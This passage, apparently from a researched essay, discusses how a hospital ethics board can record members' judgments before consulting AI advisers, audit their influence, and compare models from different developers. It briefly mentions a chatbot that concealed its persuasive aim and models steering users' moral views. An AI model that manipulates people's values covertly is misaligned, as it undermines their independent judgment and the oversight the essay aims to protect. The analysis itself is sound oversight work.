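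The benefit seems to come from reading and thinking without the model, since people who never had it also did well. Participants did not have to commit to a verdict before using the model, so the experiment supports the first step of the procedure more than the later ones. The essay scores measured how well people used the documents, not whether they reached the right decision, so they are easier to apply to moral questions than measures of diagnostic accuracy. They suggest that a board with half an hour should start without AI, while a board with ten minutes may have to choose between a better argument and a more independent one.

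Time pressure also affects how far people follow advice. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate in view. The usual measure of movement is the weight of advice,

w = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

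which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The experts' average was 0.51. It was 0.48 when they could take their time and 0.54 when they had a ten-second countdown.

Moving halfway makes sense if the adviser is as accurate as the expert and their errors are independent, because the average of their estimates is then the best guess. The AI did bring the experts' estimates closer to the truth overall. But in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment about whether the sample contained enough tumour cells for a genetic test, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in 29.

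The figure of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of movement. An expert who first says 50, sees advice of 60 and ends at 40 has moved away from the advice, so the usual formula gives −1, but theirs gives 0.33. Estimates made two weeks apart would also differ somewhat without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure that difference.

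The pathologists still shifted their answers much more than the radiologists, who had given theirs minutes before seeing the AI's assessment. The pathologists' first answers were two weeks old and probably half forgotten. Resistance may therefore depend on having just given an answer, although the record is equally good evidence after either delay. But estimating a percentage differs from making a yes-or-no diagnosis, so an experiment would have to vary the delay on a single task to test this.

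### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed rules for recording first judgments. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and several other experts confirmed the match. An official inquiry found circular reasoning, which can happen when examiners who already know a suspect's print start to see its features in a blurred print from the crime scene. Similarly, a board member who reads the adviser's recommendation before the case file may notice mainly the facts that support it.

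Linear sequential unmasking prevents this by having examiners analyse and document the print from the crime scene before they see the suspect's print. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), a letter by the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues, adds rules for revision. Examiners state how confident they are in their first analysis. They may revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but changing a confident one calls for an extra check, such as a review by another examiner who doesn't know the result. A stricter version forbids changes to confident judgments.

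A later, expanded version applies the method to any decision based on evidence. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends starting with the evidence that is most objective and relevant and least likely to bias the reader. Investigators should also form their own hypothesis before they hear anyone else's. Laboratories had little practical guidance on this, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers them a way to do it in casework. Dror also warns against checks by people who know the first result. In 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified a finding, because that examiner had known the first one's conclusions. The hospital would make the same mistake if it gave the adviser's report to a colleague who was checking a member's change of mind.

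Researchers used old casework to test whether examiners need such rules, because they could detect changed judgments only by comparing them with the original files. Stewart and Kukucka report that fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints when researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In this small experiment, six examiners, who did not know they were being tested, changed four of 24 judgments. They also changed two of another 24 when they received no such information, so part of the 17% was probably ordinary inconsistency.

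These rules only partly apply to moral questions. An examiner should ignore a confession because it has no bearing on whether two prints match, but a moral argument may give a board member a good reason to change her mind. A ban on revising confident judgments would have kept many of the doctors in Oken's survey from telling patients that they had cancer. The milder rule makes more sense for an ethics board. If a member was very sure that the hospital had to keep its promise and changes her mind after reading the report, a colleague who hasn't read it could judge the case too.

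The hospital could also reveal the advice in stages, showing the considerations on each side first and the recommendation last. Le and colleagues tested something similar on guesses about house prices. People who saw the evidence for and against every option, without a recommendation, decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation with its supporting evidence. But they were also slightly less likely to follow the AI when it was right.

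At least one project applies the human-first order to ethics. The *AI Delphi Experiment* takes its name from the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's answers and then answer again. Its panellists consider 15 hypothetical requests to an AI, such as help with contesting a clearly justified eviction or with challenging a relative's sincere religious beliefs. In the first round, they write what the AI should do, which principle they are applying and what objection they expect from others. In the second round, they see answers from the other panellists and three AI models, and can revise their own. The organizer withholds the models' answers until then so that they cannot influence the first round.

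The question about expected objections is a good addition to any record, because it shows which counterarguments a person had considered before an AI raised them. But panellists see the human and AI answers at the same time, so it's unclear which of these caused a revision in the second round. Showing the human answers in the second round and the AI answers in a third would separate their effects.

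### What an auditor can learn from the records

Suppose the nine members of the hospital's board rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it would be to break the promise and move the elderly patient. One member first rates it 30. The adviser's rating is 80, and after reading its report she changes her rating to 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.4.

Now suppose the nine first ratings are 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 50, and any rating above 50 counts as approval. Nobody approves before seeing the report. If all the members give the advice a weight of 0.4, their ratings end up between 38 and 62, and four of them approve. With a weight of 0.5, they end up between 45 and 65 and six approve, so the board votes to break the promise. The ratings have also moved closer together, which looks like a growing consensus even if the members never spoke to each other. The minutes would show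 a vote of six to three. From the first ratings, a reader would also learn that none of the nine members had been willing to approve until they all read the same report.

An auditor needs many such records, because one person's change of mind can have many causes. The next table covers two years of the board's ratings. Each half-year has 12 cases about promises and therefore 108 pairs of ratings. The numbers are invented, and the adviser's rating is always 80.

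| Half-year | Average first rating | Average final rating | Average movement | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 41 | 57 | 16 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 49 | 61 | 12 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 56 | 66 | 10 | 0.42 |

The first ratings have risen by 26 points, and by the end the average member already approves of breaking promises when they open the report. An auditor who looked only at the size of the revisions would miss this and conclude that the adviser's influence had halved. One who looked only at the weight of advice would conclude that nothing had changed. Audits should therefore track first ratings over time as well as revisions. The adviser may not have caused the rise, since a new law or a persuasive chairman could have the same effect. An unexposed panel that judged the same cases would help to tell these explanations apart.

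The auditor should calculate the weight by dividing the average movement by the average gap, as in the table, instead of averaging individual weights. A member who goes from 78 to 75 after seeing advice of 80 has an individual weight of −1.5, though she has barely moved. If her first rating had been exactly 80, the formula would have divided by zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out more generally that when a first answer already agrees with the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. This will be true of more of a board's records as the board comes to share its adviser's views.

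Ratings would move somewhat even without advice. The auditor can measure this by having members rate a random selection of cases twice without showing them a report in between. If the average rating in those cases rises from 30 to 34, perhaps through regression to the mean, only 16 of the 20 points of movement are due to the report, and the weight falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

An auditor will find it harder to tell whether members follow good advice more than bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* sorts cases of initial disagreement into four outcomes, according to whether the person or the AI was right and whether the person changed the answer. Without known right answers, an auditor of moral judgments can see only who changed. Training exercises can partly solve this problem. The auditor could plant an error that everyone would recognize once they noticed it, such as a survival rate that contradicts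 the file. If members give sound reports a weight of 0.4 and flawed ones 0.35, they are hardly checking. If the weight for flawed reports drops to 0.05, they are reading critically, at least for factual errors. They could still accept a report that has its facts right but takes a mistaken view of promises.

Members' stated reasons for revising help with this. If they mostly cite facts they had missed, the hospital should improve its case files. If they mostly write that they now weigh promises differently, the auditor has found a change in values and can ask which argument produced it. These explanations are only a starting point, because people are often wrong about what influenced them, as most participants in the follow-up to the trolley study were.

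### What the procedure costs and how long it works

Answering before consulting AI may take less extra time than expected. The radiologists who did so spent a median of 152 seconds on each X-ray, compared with 139 for the others, and the mean times were almost identical. But 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and clicking through a list of findings is quicker than writing down moral reasons. If writing the reasons takes 20 minutes per case, nine members who each do this for 24 cases a year will spend a total of 72 hours on it.

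A more serious problem is that recording a judgment first can entrench it. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who saw its output before answering. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For findings that they had reported and the AI had not flagged, they would have asked for a second opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. An ethics board could require a second opinion whenever a member's confident first judgment differs widely from the AI's advice, whether or not she changes her mind.

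Another way to limit entrenchment is to never ask people to revise their judgments. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

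The gain came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second person sided with the AI more than half the time. The procedure is therefore less attractive for a board whose main task is to catch an adviser's moral errors.

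The records can also become a formality. Members who know that a well-written report is coming may enter a quick guess, or ask a chatbot beforehand and copy its reasons. In the X-ray study, about three-quarters of the radiologists' likelihood estimates stayed at the preset value of 0%. Most findings were absent, so many of these estimates were probably sincere, but Fogliato and colleagues could not tell which ones were. A form without preset values avoids that ambiguity. The hospital could also look for first judgments that took a few seconds or repeat the same phrases in every case, and occasionally ask a member to defend her first judgment aloud before she sees the advice.

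A member who conscientiously records her judgment before reading the adviser's report may still be influenced by its reports on earlier cases. Suppose that 5% of each revision carries over to her first rating of the next similar case. With a weight of advice of 0.4, the gap between her first rating and the adviser's then shrinks by 2% per case and halves after 34 cases, or 17 months at two cases a month. The figures in the table follow this pattern. Nobody has measured the real carry-over, which could be much smaller or larger. Members who talk to chatbots at home may also move towards similar views, even without the hospital's adviser.

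This can happen even if every member follows the rules by answering alone and on time in every case. The hospital should therefore start recording judgments before it introduces an adviser, because it can't reconstruct those judgments later from members who have worked with one for two years.

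## Which judgment should count when the earlier and later ones differ

Suppose a member of the hospital's board wrote in her first year that breaking a promise to a patient's family is wrong, even if it saves more years of life. Two years and 48 reports later, she thinks it is often right. She may have learned something, or the adviser may have distorted her judgment. Her records show when she changed her mind and what reasons she gave, but either explanation could account for them.

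Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students a similar question about the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he begs, how do they know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who is begging?

### The case for the earlier judgment

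The crew should trust the earlier Ulysses. The social theorist Jon Elster has used the story to explain why people restrict their own future choices. In *Ulysses Revisited* he writes that they may want to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences, or time-inconsistency, as when somebody plans to save money but spends it on payday. They can remove an option, make it harder to choose, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. A hospital that requires a second opinion before a member revises a confident judgment makes revision harder.

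Ulysses expects to lose his judgment only while the Sirens sing. The board member's case is harder, because her values have changed but she still reasons clearly. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a closer parallel. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to revoke it.

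Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably consider herself still bound by her promise. He holds that a person's survival over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. She may feel that the young man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

Without such a break between selves, Parfit (1984) thinks in *Reasons and Persons*, the earlier wish binds only if something like addiction or the Sirens' song clouds the person's later judgment. He gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Similarly, a board member can't give her first judgment lasting authority by adding a note that nobody should believe her if she changes her mind.

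The idea of successive selves doesn't give it that authority either. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) points out that if one self cannot bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The earlier self's claim to decide for the later one weakens as the person changes.

Parfit's two versions of the story also differ by one word. In 1973 the young man asks his wife to regard her future husband as a "later self", and in 1984 as a "corrupted later self". The middle-aged landowner might reply that he changed his mind because he had learned something about farming. A hospital that calls a change of mind corruption has to show that the person had not simply learned something.

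### The case for the later judgment

The later judgment usually rests on more facts and arguments. After two years, the board member has seen how dozens of cases turned out and has considered objections that had not occurred to her before. But more arguments improve a judgment only if they are fairly selected. If each of the 48 reports gave three arguments for counting years of life and one for keeping promises, she has read 144 on one side and 48 on the other. That ratio reflects how the adviser writes its reports and is not evidence of which side is right.

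Parfit considers whether people should generally trust their later values more than their earlier ones. Someone who expects to grow wiser should, but judgment can also decline. He remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions. Assuming that judgment will improve seems to him no more justified in general than assuming that it will decline.

He also argues that if people doubt their present values enough to take their own past and future values seriously, they should give the same weight to the values of other people who are as likely to be right. By this reasoning, the board member's first judgment is useful because she formed it without the advice, not because it was hers. A colleague who never saw the advice could provide the same kind of evidence.

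### Advance directives and the case of Margo

Doctors face a similar conflict when a patient with dementia has signed an advance directive, which gives written instructions for her future care. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) retells the best-known example. Margo has advanced Alzheimer's disease and can't remember her carers' names, but she paints, listens to the same songs over and over, and is remarkably happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if she had earlier refused, in writing, any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia. If she then develops a curable illness, they must either let her die while she is happy or override her earlier decision.

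Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, sides with the earlier decision, provided the person didn't change their mind while still competent. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later asks for one. If he pleads for blood while of sound mind, doctors should give it to him. If an accident has deranged him and he pleads for it in that state, giving it would violate his autonomy.

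In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death when the patient can still enjoy life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that people are poor at predicting how illness will affect them. They often overestimate the harm, but patients adapt and come to care about other things.

Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo, but both their arguments favour the board member's later judgment. The board member is still competent, so Dworkin's rule lets her cancel her earlier decision. Dresser's point about prediction suggests that the board member knew less about such cases before she had dealt with any.

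However, Dworkin's main argument concerns people's right to shape their own lives, whereas the hospital consults its board to find out what it should do for someone else. He contrasts his view with an "evidentiary" one, on which others should respect people's choices because people usually know best what is good for them. He concedes that on this view the case for following old directives is very weak. The hospital's question is also evidentiary, because it has to work out which of the member's judgments is more likely to be right, and it can't do that by respecting her autonomy.

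Sergeant discusses another argument for the earlier judgment. The ethicist Karin Jongsma holds that a change of values should not override a directive if the disease dictated the change and the patient did not choose it. The same argument could apply to changes that an AI caused. Sergeant objects that people don't choose most of the influences on their values, including their parents and education, and that others respect those values because the person affirms them. This is a good reason to treat the board member's new view as her own, but she could sincerely affirm a mistake that the adviser taught her.

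### Tests for learning and distortion

The hospital can learn more from how she came to change her mind. One test is whether she would have approved beforehand of the way her mind was changed. The test applies only to the method, because nobody approves in advance of a conclusion they still reject. When she records her first judgments, she could also record what should change her mind, such as evidence that families rarely rely on these promises, and what should not, such as hearing the same argument 48 times. Most people would presumably object to a chatbot that concealed its aim, as the one in the Hong Kong experiment did. But people can be as prejudiced about methods as about conclusions. Some of the doctors in Oken's survey might have refused in advance to let their patients' complaints influence them.

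The hospital could also check whether her change of view lasts without AI. She would work without the adviser for a few months, reread her original reasons, hear objections to her new view and judge again. The shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured mostly lasted for two weeks without AI in both groups, although the groups had heard arguments for opposite theories. A lasting change is therefore probably sincere but may still be a mistake. Hearing objections is a more informative test than time without AI, but the experiment did not include it.

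She should also be able to state and defend her reason without the report in front of her. She has probably learned something if she cites a fact she did not know two years ago, but she may not have if she can say only that the reports were convincing. A fluent defence is weaker evidence, because she may be reciting arguments that the adviser supplied along with the conclusion. A colleague could test her understanding by asking whether she would still break the promise for one extra year of life instead of ten, since someone who understands an argument can usually say where it stops applying.

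Reflection of this kind has limits. According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin holds that autonomous people must identify with their values after critical reflection, and that nothing may have influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to them. Vice argues that people can meet both conditions and still not be autonomous.

### Whether the opposite advice would have worked as well

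The last test is whether the opposite advice would have moved her just as easily. If so, her agreement is no evidence for the adviser's view, for the same reason that the agreement of Goldman's blind followers is no evidence for the view they follow.

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, two models moved comparable people about equally far towards opposite moral theories. Both groups could in principle have learned something, one about duties and the other about consequences. But a hospital must either keep a promise or break it. If its board's verdict depends on which instructions a developer gave its model, the verdict doesn't help the hospital check that developer's product.

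Nobody can run this test on one person, because she can't unhear the first set of arguments. The hospital would have to randomly assign comparable people to advice for or against the same action, then compare how much weight each group gave the advice, not how many points it moved. Suppose their first ratings average 30. Advice of 80 moves one group to 50, and advice of 10 moves the other to 22. Both groups gave the advice a weight of 0.4, because each moved 40% of the way toward it. Comparing the points moved, 20 and 8, would wrongly suggest a preference for the first argument.

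One objection is that good teachers can also lead people to opposing views. A philosophy lecturer may persuade her students of utilitarianism one week and of Kant's ethics the next, and few people would say that she had corrupted them, because being open to arguments on both sides is part of thinking well.

Her students differ in what happens after they have heard both sides. The hospital could have each group read the other group's arguments and judge again. Suppose the groups' averages are 60 and 35 after the first round. If they move to 48 and 46 after the second, people are probably weighing the arguments, but if they move only to 58 and 38, people are mostly keeping the view they formed with the first adviser. Even groups that converge could share a bias, but their view would no longer depend on which adviser they happened to hear first. Lyu and colleagues did not have participants talk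 to the second model, so their experiment can't show which would have happened.

The objection also limits what this test can prove. Most people would have different moral views if other parents had raised them, but this doesn't make their views false. Likewise, a board member who would have followed the opposite advice may still be right, but the hospital can't count her agreement as support for the adviser. Different parents also pass on different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a population, while a popular chatbot may pass on the same mistake to millions of people.

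### How sealed records age

Later contact with AI can't alter a sealed record of moral judgments. But moral views also change for other reasons, so AI may not have caused a difference between the record and present opinion.

American opinion on same-sex marriage is a well-documented example. Since 1996, Gallup has polled Americans on whether the law should recognize such marriages as valid. *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (Gallup, 2026) gives the latest figure, and earlier Gallup polls give the previous ones.

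| Year | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% |
| 2004 | 42% |
| 2009 | 40% |
| 2015 | 60% |
| 2022 | 71% |
| 2026 | 65% |

If an institution had recorded the public's judgment in 1996 and kept it as a standard of comparison, it would have found a 44-point change by May 2022. ChatGPT was released six months later, so chatbot advice can't explain any of that change.

The decline in support since 2022 has coincided with the spread of chatbots, but it is weak evidence of an effect of AI. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the 2026 poll covered 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of 4 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of almost 6 points, about the size of the decline. The decline is also concentrated among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% to 37%, while support among Democrats stayed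 at 87%. A general effect of chatbots would probably have shown up among Democrats too. Gallup notes that the change came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes.

### Changes in values, facts and meaning

When people today disagree with an old record, their values may have changed, the facts may have changed, or the question may have come to mean something else. In 1996, Americans could only guess what would happen if the law recognized same-sex marriages. By 2025 there were more than 800,000 married same-sex couples. Supporting recognition also used to mean changing the law, and now it means keeping it. Someone who dislikes legal upheaval could have said no then and yes now without any change in values. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the share of Americans who considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable also rose, from 40%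 in 2001 to 71% in 2022.

Small differences in a questionnaire can also affect the answers. Gallup used to ask about "marriages between homosexuals" and later about marriages between same-sex couples. In May 2006, it put each version to half of its sample, and 39% were in favour with the old wording and 42% with the new (Gallup, 2025). The order of questions may have had a larger effect. In May 2004, 42% were in favour when interviewers had first asked about gay rights and relations, compared with between 32% and 36% in four other polls Gallup lists from that year, which did not ask those questions first. An institution should therefore seal the whole questionnaire and case file along with the answers.

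It can then separate the effect of new facts by asking people to judge the old file again and then an updated one. Suppose the hospital's board gave a case an average rating of 30 in the sealed record. Today the same members give the original file an average of 42 and the updated file 55. New facts account for 13 points of the 25-point rise, and a change in values or meaning accounts for the other 12.

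Health researchers have studied changes in meaning, which they call "response shift". *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. The researchers suspected that participants had begun to judge themselves by a stricter standard. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier state again by their present standards.

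*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient who rates his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards, but then decides that the first rating should have been 6. His apparent improvement shrinks from three points to one. A board member could similarly reread her old reasons and say what rating she would use today to express them. If the average answer is 36, 6 of the 12 remaining points come from using the scale differently and 6 from a change of view. The written reasons make this more reliable than memory alone, though she may still read them in the light of what she now believes.

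For moral questions, the method needs to separate changes in people's priorities from other kinds of response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists three kinds, in which people change their internal standards, their priorities, or their understanding of the concept. All three make scores harder for health researchers to compare, but the hospital's record should show changes in priorities, such as giving promises less weight. Separating these changes from the others will be difficult. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview-based studies, found that changes in priorities and in understanding commonly occurred together.

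### Expiry dates and reviews

An institution could stop using sealed records after a fixed period or give them less weight each year. Equaldex, a website that rates countries on gay rights, gives polls less weight as they age (*Do you think marriages between same-sex couples should or should not be*). Its index appears to multiply a poll's weight by about 0.75 each year, which halves it in less than two and a half years. A poll from 1996 now counts for almost nothing.

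This makes sense for an index of current opinion, but a sealed record is useful because it is old. A fixed schedule also doesn't allow for how unevenly opinion changes. American views on same-sex marriage changed little between 2004 and 2009, then shifted by 20 points by 2015.

The hospital could test its records every few years on people who avoid AI, instead of setting one date for everything. If their judgments on a question have moved as far from the record as those of AI users, the record no longer measures AI's influence on that question. If only AI users' judgments have moved, the hospital should investigate. The comparison becomes less reliable as AI comes to influence even the people who avoid it, which is another reason to check early and often.

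In that investigation, reviewers should use an old record to raise questions, not to settle them. They could list the reasons it contains and check which ones the board has since answered and which it has merely stopped mentioning. Suppose several members wrote in 2026 that families who can't trust a doctor's promise will hide information from the hospital. If members later recorded why this happens less often than people feared, the board has probably learned something. If the point disappears from the records after the board starts using the adviser, the board should discuss it again, whatever it then decides.

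Urgent cases can't wait for a review. The usual advice to choose whichever option is easier to reverse doesn't help when either choice about the intensive care bed could lead to a death. The hospital would then have to follow its normal voting rule and mark the decision for later review.

### What people would have thought without AI

Every use of old records relies on an assumption about how views would have developed without AI, and that assumption becomes harder to check each year. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 2.4 points a year between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, it would have reached about 80% in 2026. An analyst who assumed this would have happened without chatbots would conclude that they lowered support by 15 points, while one who assumed support would have stayed at 71% would conclude that they lowered it by 6. The party figures suggest that both conclusions would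 be largely wrong.

AI also changes jobs, laws, friendships and hospitals, and all of these changes affect people's moral views. The institution can avoid part of the problem by asking only what people would think in the present world if they had received no moral advice from AI. It can answer this narrower question for a few months of use by comparing randomized groups, but nobody can answer it for a whole generation. For dilemmas that exist only because of AI, there is also no earlier opinion to compare.

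Even if people knew that the earlier and later judgments differed, they would disagree about whether the change was a corruption. A committed utilitarian could see the utilitarian model's effect on participants as moral progress, while a believer in strict duties would see it as damage. The tests for learning avoid taking sides on this because they examine how a view responds to facts and objections, not its content. They are not completely neutral, since somebody who thinks that morality rests on tradition or revelation may see no merit in a conviction that yields to argument. But people with very different moral views could still object to a developer deciding what the public believes by rewriting a model's instructions. The hospital could ask such people to agree on the tests before it introduces an adviser, when none of them knows whose views the adviser will favour.

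## Advisers from different developers

An institution can also consult models from several developers about the same case and have people look more closely where the models disagree. This is the easiest of the four safeguards to set up, but it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Someone who doesn't use any of the advisers writes the case file.
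2. A clerk sends the same file and the same question to each model in a new session, so that no model receives another's answer.
3. Each model returns a rating, a verdict and reasons.
4. If the verdicts differ, or the ratings differ by more than an amount set in advance, the board gives the case a full discussion.
5. The board also examines a random sample of the cases on which the advisers agreed.

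The models should not see each other's answers, because a model that does may simply follow them. Board members should still record their own judgments before seeing any of the answers.

How many mistakes a second adviser exposes depends on the error correlation ρ. Suppose two advisers are each wrong on a fraction p of yes-or-no questions. When one of them is wrong, the other contradicts it with probability

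(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, the second contradicts 90% of the first one's mistakes when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, 45% when it is 0.5, and 18% when it is 0.8.

### Whether different developers make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that together covered more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

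More accurate models were more alike in their mistakes. On Helm, when both models were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while having the same developer added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, accuracy added 5 points and having the same developer added 7. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A buyer who picked these two for their different brands would in effect have had only one adviser.

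*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. An error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three such models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

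The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will both be off by 50 points in the same direction, however differently they arrived at the number. The human range also comes from earlier research, not these questions, so the true gap between people and models may be smaller. But the models also shared a bias that averaging their forecasts would not remove. On average, they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points.

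Tests of more recent models find somewhat lower correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two chatbot responses was better and compared their choices with the dataset's labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the labels 92% of the time on a general set, with an error correlation of 0.56. On a set about the safety of responses, they matched the labels 71% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.60.

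Changing developers made little difference. On the general set, the average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers. On a mixed set of questions, the correlation was 0.46 between models from different developers and 0.53 between models from the same developer. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.40, respectively.

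Consulting a different model is still much better than asking the same one again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models.

| Judges | Error correlation ρ | What three are worth |
|---|---|---|
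| People, typical range cited by Spiro | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Models on a harder question set, across developers (Chen) | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general set (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same models, safety set | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Older models, forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Even these figures can understate the risk that every adviser is wrong at once. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. The rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.1%. The estimate rests on 17 problems, so it is imprecise, but it is consistent with all the models failing a few problems for the same reason.

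A majority vote among models is therefore a poor way to use them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had the correct answer. A lawyer who looked into every dissent would have found it but, with 15 models, would also have looked into a great many mistaken dissents.

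### Agreement on moral questions

Those correlations all depend on an answer key, which moral questions usually lack, so researchers measure how often models agree instead.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and to human annotators. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91% of the time and pairs of people 88%, but the models' reasons were much more alike than people's. For everyday actions that they judged wrong, models and people chose one or more principles from a list of ten. The overlap between two sets of principles (the number in both, divided by the number in either) averaged 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

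The models' reasons also differed from people's, which matters for the hospital. In questions about duties and excuses, people chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle (27% of their choices), but the models chose it far less. The models tended to condemn the whole situation instead. For example, when a driver refused to pay a toll because he had stolen the car, people and models all rejected the excuse, but most people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong.

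If this holds for medical cases, three advisers from three developers could all give too little weight to the promise made to the patient's family, and their agreement would hide the problem. The evidence is thin, since the study used only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and the researchers selected the questions. A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with what produced its verdict.

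Models from different developers differ in some of the values they express. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six developers rate the wrongness of acts in 116 short scenes that a sample of Americans had already rated. The scenes were based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Models from the same developer tended to rate the scenes similarly, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty.

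Most of the models nevertheless differed from the American sample in the same direction, judging violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For nearly every developer, the more capable models were further from the human ratings. The sample was small and the models are now old. But if the pattern persists, a hospital that compares two leading advisers will notice where one judges disloyalty more leniently than the other, but miss how far both differ from its patients' judgments.

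### Disagreement that comes from the wording

Longer and messier cases produce more disagreement. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models from different developers to assign blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, and pairs of models agreed on 71% of the conflicts on average.

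Much of the remaining 29% may be noise. The researchers presented the same conflict in different ways and counted how often a model's verdict changed.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, same question asked again | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| Trivial edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 23% |
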